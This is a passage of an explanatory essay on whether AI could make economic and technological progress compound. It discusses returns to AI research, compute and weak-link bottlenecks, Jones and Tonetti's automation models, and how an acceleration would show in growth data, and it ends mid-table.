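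The support is weaker for institutions. Mobs destroyed Hargreaves's spinning jennies more than once, and the courts would not have upheld his patent because he had already sold some of the machines. More inventions would not have solved either problem, and might have provoked more riots. Institutions can also get worse as an economy grows richer, and Crawford accepts that some of the forces behind progress have already reversed. John Hassler, who chaired the committee for the 2025 economics prize, similarly warned in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025) that growth "cannot be taken for granted".

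## Can AI research replace population growth in the feedback loop?

Kremer's feedback loop broke when better technology stopped producing more people. AI could restore it, because a company whose AI software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many machine researchers on the same chips. Research then accelerates if the number of machine researchers grows faster than discoveries become harder to make.

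### Software in place of people

Suppose AI can do every part of AI research as well as people can. Let C be computing power, and let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power yields. Research labour is then

L = C × A

Ord traces this step back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999, who used it to model AI speeding up the improvement of computer chips. Putting it into the idea production function gives

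yearly gain in A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^φ = δ × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

If computing power stays constant, only A changes on the right-hand side of the equation, so the growth exponent is λ + φ, compared with φ alone for a fixed number of human researchers. Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1, or equivalently, if the returns to research, r = λ / (1 − φ), are above 1.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains r by considering a doubling of all the research done so far. If r is 1, efficiency also doubles, which provides twice as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so the growth rate stays constant. If r is above 1, the number of researchers grows by more than the work required, and progress speeds up.

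The AI loop is weaker in one respect than the Malthusian loop in Kremer's model. Doubling technology supported eight times as many inventors in that model, but doubling software efficiency supports only twice as many AI researchers. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, the figures for the American economy, the Malthusian loop would have produced steady exponential growth, while growth from the AI loop would slow down. For the AI loop to accelerate, discoveries in AI software must therefore be easier to build on than discoveries in general. The AI loop does have the advantage of speed, because adding a researcher doesn't take three decades.

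### One path above the threshold and one below

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast progress could accelerate if r is above 1. They use a λ of 1.40 and a φ of −0.01, so r is about 1.4. The λ and φ values are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training AI models about every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next one takes only 76% as long.

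The table compares this path with two others that start at the same speed. The path below the threshold has a λ of 0.75 and a φ of 0. Computing power is constant on all three paths.

| Time taken | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
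| All nine doublings | 17 months | 3.4 years | 7.4 years |

Nine doublings raise efficiency 512-fold. If r is 1.4, progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Two months later, the formula gives infinite efficiency. If r is 0.75, efficiency rises without limit, roughly as the fourth power of time. That is much faster than linear growth, but the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

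The speed of the acceleration depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, but growth models usually keep λ at or below 1 to account for duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to limited data, but hope their estimates of r are more reliable. If r is still 1.4 but λ is 0.75, progress takes about two and a half years to become ten times as fast, instead of one and a half.

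Computing power is unlikely to stay constant, and this matters most if r is below 1. If computing power grows at a rate n, software efficiency eventually grows at r × n / (1 − r). With r at 0.75, efficiency grows three times as fast as computing power. If people did the research and their number grew at the same rate n, efficiency would grow only 0.75 times as fast as the number of researchers. Even with r below 1, the loop can therefore produce fast, steady exponential growth, which is compounding in the strict sense, but only while companies keep adding chips.

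All these paths start from today's pace and leave out the jump in research labour when automation is complete. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a task that takes a researcher eight hours. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading AI companies employ thousands. Progress could therefore speed up greatly at first, even if r is below 1 and the speed-up later fades.

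The size of this first jump is hard to estimate because the idea production function puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. It implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come after others.

### The time each round takes

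Waiting also affects the acceleration itself, because companies improve AI in rounds. A single training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

With an r of 1.4, growth slows considerably if each gain becomes available only at the end of a three-month round. If the formula for the yearly gain stays the same, efficiency rises 18-fold in 18 months, compared with about 1,900-fold on the continuous path. After three years it has risen about 330,000-fold, but it never becomes infinite.

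Ord showed that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, shrinks fast enough. In an example based on Solomonoff's, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings completed after four years.

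Shorter rounds do not lead to infinity in a finite time if they shrink too slowly. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so no finite gain per round, however large, is enough. If the rounds take 1, ¼, ⅑ of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into about 20 months, and even adding the same fixed amount each round leads to infinity.

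Ord doubts that generation times can shrink towards zero. Some rounds of improvement take seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software that manages its own work. Better training methods take months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fast loops probably run out of improvements soon if the slow ones make no progress. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, a fixed percentage gain per round produces exponential growth.

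Before then, growth can still accelerate dramatically. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rising from 10% to 20% and then 30%. If this pattern continued, capability would stay finite at every date, though someone using the standard formula might think it was heading towards infinity. Even continuous growth can accelerate without reaching infinity, for instance if each researcher's contribution rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

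This is a strong reason not to take the dates in these models literally, but it only slightly weakens the claim that AI will make progress compound. That claim requires no more than sustained exponential growth, and Ord's most plausible path includes a long period of it.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For each area, Ho and Whitfill measured progress by how fast the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard fell, and research effort by the number of published papers. They used Bayesian statistics to find the values of λ and φ that fitted both trends.

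The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, at 1.9, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. The interval was 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning, so the data for these two areas are consistent with either acceleration or slowdown.

The next table compares some of these results with the earlier figures for other technologies, converted to r with λ set to 1. The chess estimate comes from a list by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, which also includes an estimate of 1.1 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints.

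| Area of research | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 5 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Whole US economy | about 0.33 |
| Corn and soybeans | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The comparison is rough because the figures for chips, crops and the whole economy count all research spending, including equipment, while AI would directly increase only the thinking. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from a similar figure of 5 for chip technology and reduce it to 3 for this reason.

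Even so, the gap between software and the whole economy is large enough that AI research could accelerate while the same kind of loop faded in most other fields. Those fields would still benefit from the supply of AI researchers. With r at one third, technology grows by 10% a year in the long run if research labour, human or AI, grows by 30% a year. The faster growth would last only as long as the supply of AI researchers kept growing.

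The estimates for AI software have several weaknesses. Researchers in one area use ideas from another, so counting only language papers leaves out some of the effort behind language models, which use a design feature from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it might raise estimates based on company data. They also had only an average rate of progress for each area, which they had to assume was constant.

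Chan and colleagues identify a bias in the other direction. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps much more in large models than in small ones. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from growth in computing power, and r would be lower if that growth stopped.

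Another problem is that the estimates measure the efficiency of training a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the efficiency of running one. Better training can also produce a more capable model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers that would equal. The estimates above 1 are therefore reasonable evidence that an accelerating loop is possible, but they cannot show that it is likely.

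### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort at OpenAI since late 2022 as a combination of staff and computing, giving computing a weight of two-thirds based on its share of the research budget. On their figures, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, spending on computing 3.7-fold, and software efficiency 3-fold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the weighted growth rate of inputs gives an r of about 0.96.

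Even that figure assumes that computing power for experiments keeps up with the number of researchers. AI researchers account for only the remaining third of research effort, so doubling their number without adding computing power raises effort by just 26%. If only their number grows, r falls to a third of its value, and the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

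That calculation assumes a middle case in which researchers can partly make up for a lack of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how far they can, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024. In its baseline model, labour and computing power were good substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for fewer experiments. In its other model, which assumes that useful experiments must be close in scale to the largest AI models, the two were strong complements, so adding researchers without more computing power would achieve very little.

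More efficient software does not let a laboratory run more experiments if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 20 experiments, each using a tenth as much as its main training run. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can train a more powerful model with the same computing power. Each experiment for the next model still needs a tenth of the computing power used in the main run, so the laboratory can still run only 20.

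One of the main open questions about the loop is therefore how well small experiments predict large results. Researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, and AI might get better at this. Ho and Whitfill propose testing the question by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. This would reveal more than analysing the same records further, because labour and computing power grew together at all the leading laboratories.

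Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill are more optimistic than the reduced figures suggest. They accept a downward adjustment for limited experiments but add an upward one because better software also lets AI do new things. They cite an estimate of 1.2 after both adjustments, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that software alone would produce accelerating progress at about 50%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the upward adjustment should be.

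### Efficiency and capability must improve together

The equation L = C × A includes the number of researchers but not what they can do, so it implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a brilliant scientist. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

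Neither automating more tasks nor expanding the AI workforce is enough alone. If AI can do only half of the tasks in a project, people must do the rest, and their labour limits output however cheap AI labour gets. At the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can replace another, automating half of the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, and automating 90% raises it at most about 370-fold. Getting near these limits also requires very abundant AI labour. If software can do new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

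Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and growth accelerates only if both are above 1. Tadepalli compared growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in laboratory staff, about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Longer tasks are rarer in METR's collection, and if the same is true of AI research, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the progress that came from more computing power, Tadepalli estimated capability returns of 3.45.

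| Returns | Baseline | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The simulations draw each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. Only efficiency fell short in 37% of them, only capability in 7%, and both in another 7%. Neither fell short in the remaining 49%, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold.

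Efficiency is probably the weaker of the two, as Tadepalli concludes, but both estimates are fragile. The capability figure relies on 96 tasks, which may not represent AI research. The efficiency figure counts only staff as a research input, and would be about 0.8 with Ho and Whitfill's combined measure of staff and computing. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training require, so growth might not accelerate even if both conditions were met.

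### Chips, robots and the rest of the economy

The loop could also include hardware, with AI designing better chips and robots building more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain that the r values of such loops can be added together, because each loop raises the amount of AI research. Suppose r is 0.6 for software and 0.6 for chips. If total research doubles, software and chips each become about 1.5 times as efficient. Either improvement alone would fall short of the doubling in AI researchers needed for acceleration, but together they supply about 2.3 times as many.

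The estimated chance of acceleration is about 65% for chip technology alone, 80% for chip production alone, and 90% for all three feedback loops together. These estimates are judgements based on limited data, and they ignore regulation and other human obstacles. The loops most likely to accelerate also take the longest to complete each cycle, because chip factories take years to build.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, develop this idea into a model of the whole economy. It extends the semi-endogenous model, in which ideas get harder to find, to several connected areas of research. It contains two kinds of feedback:

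- In the technological loop, research and automation in one area make research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers.
- In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research, which raises output again.

Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Estimates of r for software alone could therefore understate the chance of acceleration, because they leave out contributions from other industries and a growing economy. But the technological loop depends on progress in areas where it may be much slower.

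In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other areas, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. They set the strength of the feedback to match recent trends in AI progress. They call the simulation simple, and it assumes full automation of software research, so it does not predict when AI will achieve that. It also extrapolates recent trends far beyond observed conditions.

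The result shows that, in such a model, AI could cause an explosion without taking over most of the research outside software. It is weaker evidence about timing, because rounds of the feedback loop that need new chips and power stations are slow. Hard-to-automate tasks do not change the result if automation advances fast enough, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

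Growth could also accelerate without any change in research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines replace workers in production. Today, each new machine soon adds little output unless the number of workers also grows. That limit disappears if machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Suppose each machine produces enough in a year to pay for 0.2 new machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 15% a year and doubles every five years, even if technology doesn't improve. If technology does improve, growth accelerates.

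Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, but that the effect of automating research alone is less clear. Automating production is therefore an important alternative to premise 3, because output could compound even if ideas kept getting harder to find. But compounding output would not mean that innovation had begun to compound.

Land and natural resources would weaken the effect, since machines cannot make more of them. In a version of the model where resources receive 5% of income, output grows at

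growth rate of TFP / 0.05

or 20 times as fast as TFP. With today's capital share of one third and a constant population, output grows only 1.5 times as fast. TFP growth of 1% a year would therefore raise output by 20% a year instead of 1.5%. If TFP kept rising only linearly, its percentage growth would decline, and the growth of output would decline with it.

The factor of 20 depends on resources keeping the same share of income. Trammell and Korinek consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, because people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. But if machines could not produce the same output with fewer resources, resources would take a growing share of income and eventually stop growth. The calculation also assumes that robots can do all the physical work of production, from mining to repairs, and progress in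 robotics has been slower than in AI software.

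## Tasks that stay slow and hold back growth

In models where machines do all the work, output can grow as fast as machines can build more machines. If people must still do a small part of the work, that part may limit how fast output grows. Michael Kremer, whose model linked population to invention, developed a theory of this problem in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that record cold made the shuttle's rubber seals brittle and they leaked, causing an explosion that better engines or computers would not have prevented. Economists call a task like sealing the shuttle's joints a weak link, because production needs it and extra effort on other tasks can't substitute for it.

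### The arithmetic of weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this idea to the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), total output depends on many tasks:

output = (a₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y₁ is the amount of the first task that gets done and a₁ is its weight in production. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks complement each other.

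At σ = 0.5, the equation works like the average speed of a journey. Suppose someone drives two stretches of equal length at 50 km/h. If a new road lets them drive the first stretch at 100 km/h, their average speed rises to 67 km/h. At 500 km/h, it rises to 91 km/h. Even if they could cover the first stretch instantly, their average would be only 100 km/h, because the second stretch would still take as long as before. By contrast, at σ = 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output infinite.

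Now suppose certain tasks account for a share s of all costs, and AI makes their output unlimited. If nothing else changes,

total output is multiplied by (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so unlimited free software multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. The table gives the multiplier for larger shares and other values of σ.

| Share of costs that AI makes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
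|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for all work that someone could do remotely on a computer. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks. At their σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only 19%.

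That calculation keeps the number of people doing the remaining work fixed, although AI would free everyone who now does cognitive tasks. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double, and output would rise by 48% rather than 19%. Retraining on that scale would take many years, so the 19% is better read as a short-run effect.

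The results depend heavily on σ, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which put the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower, because those estimates also include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines. A newer draft uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog reply to their work.

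### A hundred million times more transistors

Computers are the best historical test of the theory, since no other important input has become so cheap so quickly. Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. American income growth stayed near 2% a year over that period. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

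Business spending also suggests that computing does not easily replace other inputs. If it did, firms would have devoted a growing share of their costs to it as its price fell. Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms use far more computing power than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

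Weak links also appear inside single jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than in 2016 and that they earn more. Radiologists do much besides reading scans, so software that speeds up the reading can make the rest of their work more valuable.

Computers may have contributed a lot even though growth stayed steady. Jones allows that growth might have slowed without electricity, semiconductors and the internet. AI could likewise keep growth at 2% for a while longer without raising it.

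### What automation contributed after 1950

In a 2019 model, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as a continuation of automation. As Jones and Tonetti summarize it, machines take over tasks at a pace set by assumption and don't improve at the tasks they already do. Weak links may then hold back growth, but growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later let the machines improve, and found that growth can stay steady while automation is far from complete. Automation raises the share of income that goes to machines, better machines lower it, and the two effects can balance.

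To find out how much automation had contributed to actual growth, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did at different dates. For American business as a whole, the average estimate rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

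In Jones and Tonetti's model, replacing a worker with a machine doesn't raise productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They suggest that a graduate today is probably only slightly better than a graduate in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer. This gives premise 2 some support, since slow human improvement held back ordinary production as well as research.

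They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. In the March 2026 draft, TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but the tasks still done by people would have limited output. Most of the benefit therefore came from automating new tasks. If AI follows the same pattern, the number of tasks it can do will matter more for growth than how well it does the ones it already does.

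The 87% estimate is uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and exceeds 100% if σ is 0.5. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti had put the loss at essentially all TFP growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

The ChatGPT estimates are a bigger problem. Jones and Tonetti open their January draft by warning that ChatGPT is the key "weak link" in their results and that the numbers could change when they improve on it. When they reran the calculation in March with half the measured rate of automation, the minimum advantage of machines over people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which is too small to support the main finding.

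ChatGPT's rate could also be too high. For the car industry, Jones and Tonetti told it to list only tasks that already existed 75 years ago, which excludes newer work such as repairing computers. If people still do much of the newer work, machines have taken over a smaller part of the economy than the list suggests.

### Simulating the next few decades

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs. Firms then hand more tasks to machines, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more research, which machines also increasingly carry out. The strength of this loop is

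Φ = r × (θ_L + θ_K × s / (1 − s))

where r is the returns to research, θ_K is the percentage by which machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, θ_L is the same for people, and s is now capital's share of income. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. If it is below 1 and population grows at a rate n, output per person eventually grows at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

In the March draft r is one third, the value that follows from Bloom and colleagues' research. Machines improve by 4.13% for each 1% of new ideas, people improve by 0.5%, and capital's share settles at 36%. This makes Φ about 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, economic growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though the economy would approach that rate extremely slowly. The eventual rate is very sensitive to Φ when Φ is near 1. At a Φ of 0.9 it is 9%, and in the January draft the feedback was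 strong enough to put Φ above 1, which makes growth explode. We therefore can't tell from past data on automation whether growth would settle or explode.

The forecasts for the next few decades are more stable. In the January draft, output per person was 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060, and growth kept accelerating for at least 75 years. In March, Jones and Tonetti lowered the 2060 figure to 13%. The newest figure, from Jones's May slides, appears to be 15%, with growth rising gradually from 2% to 3% a year. A 15% gain over four decades would be hard to see in the statistics, since incomes would more than double over that time on the old trend alone.

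What happens after that depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulated three possibilities:

| Tasks that only people can do | Capital's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | Stays near today's level | Rises slowly towards 19% a year |
| 3% forever | Falls to zero | Falls to about 0.5% a year |

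In the last case, machines eventually do 97% of the tasks at almost no cost, and nearly all income goes to the people who do the rest. Growth then slows to the rate at which those people improve. The three paths look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell which one the economy was on, even after decades of gentle acceleration.

All these figures assume that AI continues the historical pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which every machine improves as fast as machines did in the computer industry. In the March draft of that simulation, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor reports that growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040 in the newer draft. Weak links are just as important in the fast simulation as in the slow one, so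 the difference comes from how fast machines improve and take over tasks.

Other economists have made forecasts for shorter periods. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, TFP would rise by less than 1% on Acemoglu's estimate and by about 7% on theirs. Both estimates predate the AI models of the past two years, and neither is large enough to put the economy on a new growth path.

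### Is AI different from earlier automation?

Jones and Tonetti's slow case treats AI as the latest in a long series of machines, each of which took over a few tasks. Bayesian Investor rejects that comparison because recent AI systems transfer what they learn from one task to another, whereas a spot-welding robot can't learn bookkeeping. On this view, AI could take over many of the remaining tasks within a few years. The historical data would not show this change coming, since they end between 2017 and 2023, before such systems had much effect on the economy.

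The post predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at every task that growth requires, and that by 2040 the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year. Its author thinks Jones and Tonetti's own model would give similar results under these assumptions. The evidence is much better for computer-based tasks than for physical ones. METR's measurements show AI completing longer and longer computer-based tasks, but the claim that physical work will follow the same trend rests mainly on early research into robot dexterity. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning about how long automation can take, since more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 robot car race organized by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

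Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects instead that the model contains nothing specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks together, so it can't represent AI that improves AI in particular. It also doesn't let researchers concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back, where improvements would be most valuable. Coey also suggests that AI may change the research process by helping scientists find and combine earlier work (a higher φ) and choose better experiments (a higher λ).

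Firms have the most to gain from removing their worst bottlenecks, but that was true in the past too, and by ChatGPT's estimates they still automated only about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, slightly less since 2000. Incentives will matter more in future only if AI makes the hard tasks easier to automate than they used to be.

Coey also suggests modelling work that people and machines do together. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does a task, and a better computer never makes a person better at it. If a nurse or electrician with an AI assistant gets more done, weak links can improve before anyone automates them. Another of Coey's suggestions is to count AI agents as a separate kind of worker whose number grows with investment. That would remove the labour shortage wherever an agent can do the whole job, which so far mostly means software. Coey admits that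 suggesting such extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them. The model by Davidson and colleagues does have a feedback loop specific to AI, and in that model hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough.

The fixed list of tasks can also mislead in the other direction, because new technology creates work that did not exist before. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks complement each other, an additional essential task can reduce output. They avoid this problem by defining tasks broadly, so that "till the soil" remains one task whether a farmer uses a hoe, an ox or a satellite-guided tractor. This keeps the model simple, but the model then can't show whether AI will create new weak links as it removes old ones.

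### Regulation, physical inputs and demand for people

Machines may not take over a task even when they can do it. In a 2023 review of the arguments about explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu judged such growth plausible once AI can replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence was unwarranted. They named regulation and physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions, and also considered whether people would keep preferring goods and services that other people provide.

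Regulation can turn an easy task into a weak link. If the law required a human doctor to approve every prescription, for example, the number of doctors would limit the number of prescriptions however good the software became. Unlike a technical obstacle, such a rule can last as long as voters want it or be repealed in a day.

Conversable Economist notes that organizations and politics can also be slow to adapt, and that land and natural resources would stay scarce. Even Bayesian Investor expects energy and similar inputs to limit growth after 2030. The post argues that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits output. This is only partly right, because if energy is hard to replace, a shortage of it limits output just as a shortage of workers does. But machines can build power stations, so the supply of energy can grow much faster than the supply of people.

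Demand for human work is harder to overcome by building more machines. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia during a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor replies that a machine economy can expand without such tasks, even if people keep doing them. Both can be right. If people spend a growing share of their income on care, teaching and sport, these services will take up a growing share of GDP and slow its growth. But chip factories and laboratories do not need services such as professional sport, so invention and industrial output could compound even while measured GDP grew slowly.

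### How fast the remaining tasks disappear

Most of the people in this debate agree that production has weak links. They disagree about how fast machines will take over the tasks that people still do, and Jones and Tonetti's equations give a simple way to compare their views. If the split of income between people and machines stays constant,

growth of output per person ≈ g + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources. For American business since 1950, g has been about −0.1%. The table uses a σ of 0.3.

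| Remaining tasks automated each year | Time for half of them to go | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (American business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.3% |
| 4% (about the rate in the computer industry) | 17 years | 5.6% |
| 10% | 7 years | 14% |
| 21% | 3.3 years | 30% |

For growth to reach the 30% a year that Bayesian Investor expects, machines would have to take over half of the remaining human tasks about every three years, more than ten times the historical pace. Nothing in the economics rules this out, and it may well happen for computer-based work. Across the whole economy, it would require many capable robots and permission to use them. The pace would also have to hold for the hardest tasks, which firms have left until last for good reasons.

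Income could still rise greatly even if a few tasks always had to be done by people. Suppose machines go from doing 81% of tasks to 97%, at almost no cost, and people never get better at the remaining 3%. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with a σ of 0.3, output per person rises almost 18-fold if everyone can move into those remaining tasks. That equals about 145 years of growth at 2% a year, but growth would stop once machines had taken over the last task they could do.

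## How a change in the growth path would show, and whether it has begun

A surge in output that ends once machines run out of tasks to take over would at first look much the same as the start of a permanent acceleration. AI could change the growth path in at least three ways:

- Output rises once to a higher level, and growth then returns to its old rate.
- The growth rate rises and stays higher, which is compounding in the strict sense.
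- The growth rate keeps rising.

The table compares these outcomes for an economy that starts at 100 and would otherwise have grown by 2% a year. In the one-off case, growth is 4% for five years and then returns to 2%. In the lasting case, it stays at 4%. In the accelerating case, growth is 3% in the first year and rises by half a percentage point every year.

| | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Growth in year 20 |
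|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 110 | 122 | 149 | 2% |
| One-off rise | 122 | 134 | 164 | 2% |
| Lasting rise in growth | 122 | 148 | 219 | 4% |
| Growth that keeps rising | 122 | 167 | 442 | 12.5% |

After five years, output is the same on all three new paths. Growth rates differ by then, but only by a percentage point, and an ordinary boom or recession moves growth by more than that. The next five years are more informative, because growth falls back, holds steady or climbs again depending on the path.

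Output figures alone still don't show the cause. Growth in AI could keep rising because companies buy more chips every year, even if the technology contributes nothing to its own improvement. To tell the difference, we also need data on what goes into research.

### How many years of data it takes

Jones and colleagues give a rough rule for telling linear from exponential growth. Suppose TFP starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate g. After t years it reaches 1 + gt on the linear path and e^(gt) on the exponential one, and the gap between them is about (gt)²/2. If σ is the measurement noise and the gap must be n times as large as the noise, the wait in years is

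t ≈ √(2nσ) / g

If n is 2, σ is 1% and g is 2%, the square root is 0.2 and the wait is 10 years, or about 12 if the noise grows with TFP.

The rule also works for telling exponential from accelerating growth. A path with a growth exponent of 2 also pulls ahead of the exponential path by about (gt)²/2, so the difference takes a similar time to show.

| Growth rate | Wait if noise is 1% | Wait if noise is 4% |
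|---|---|---|
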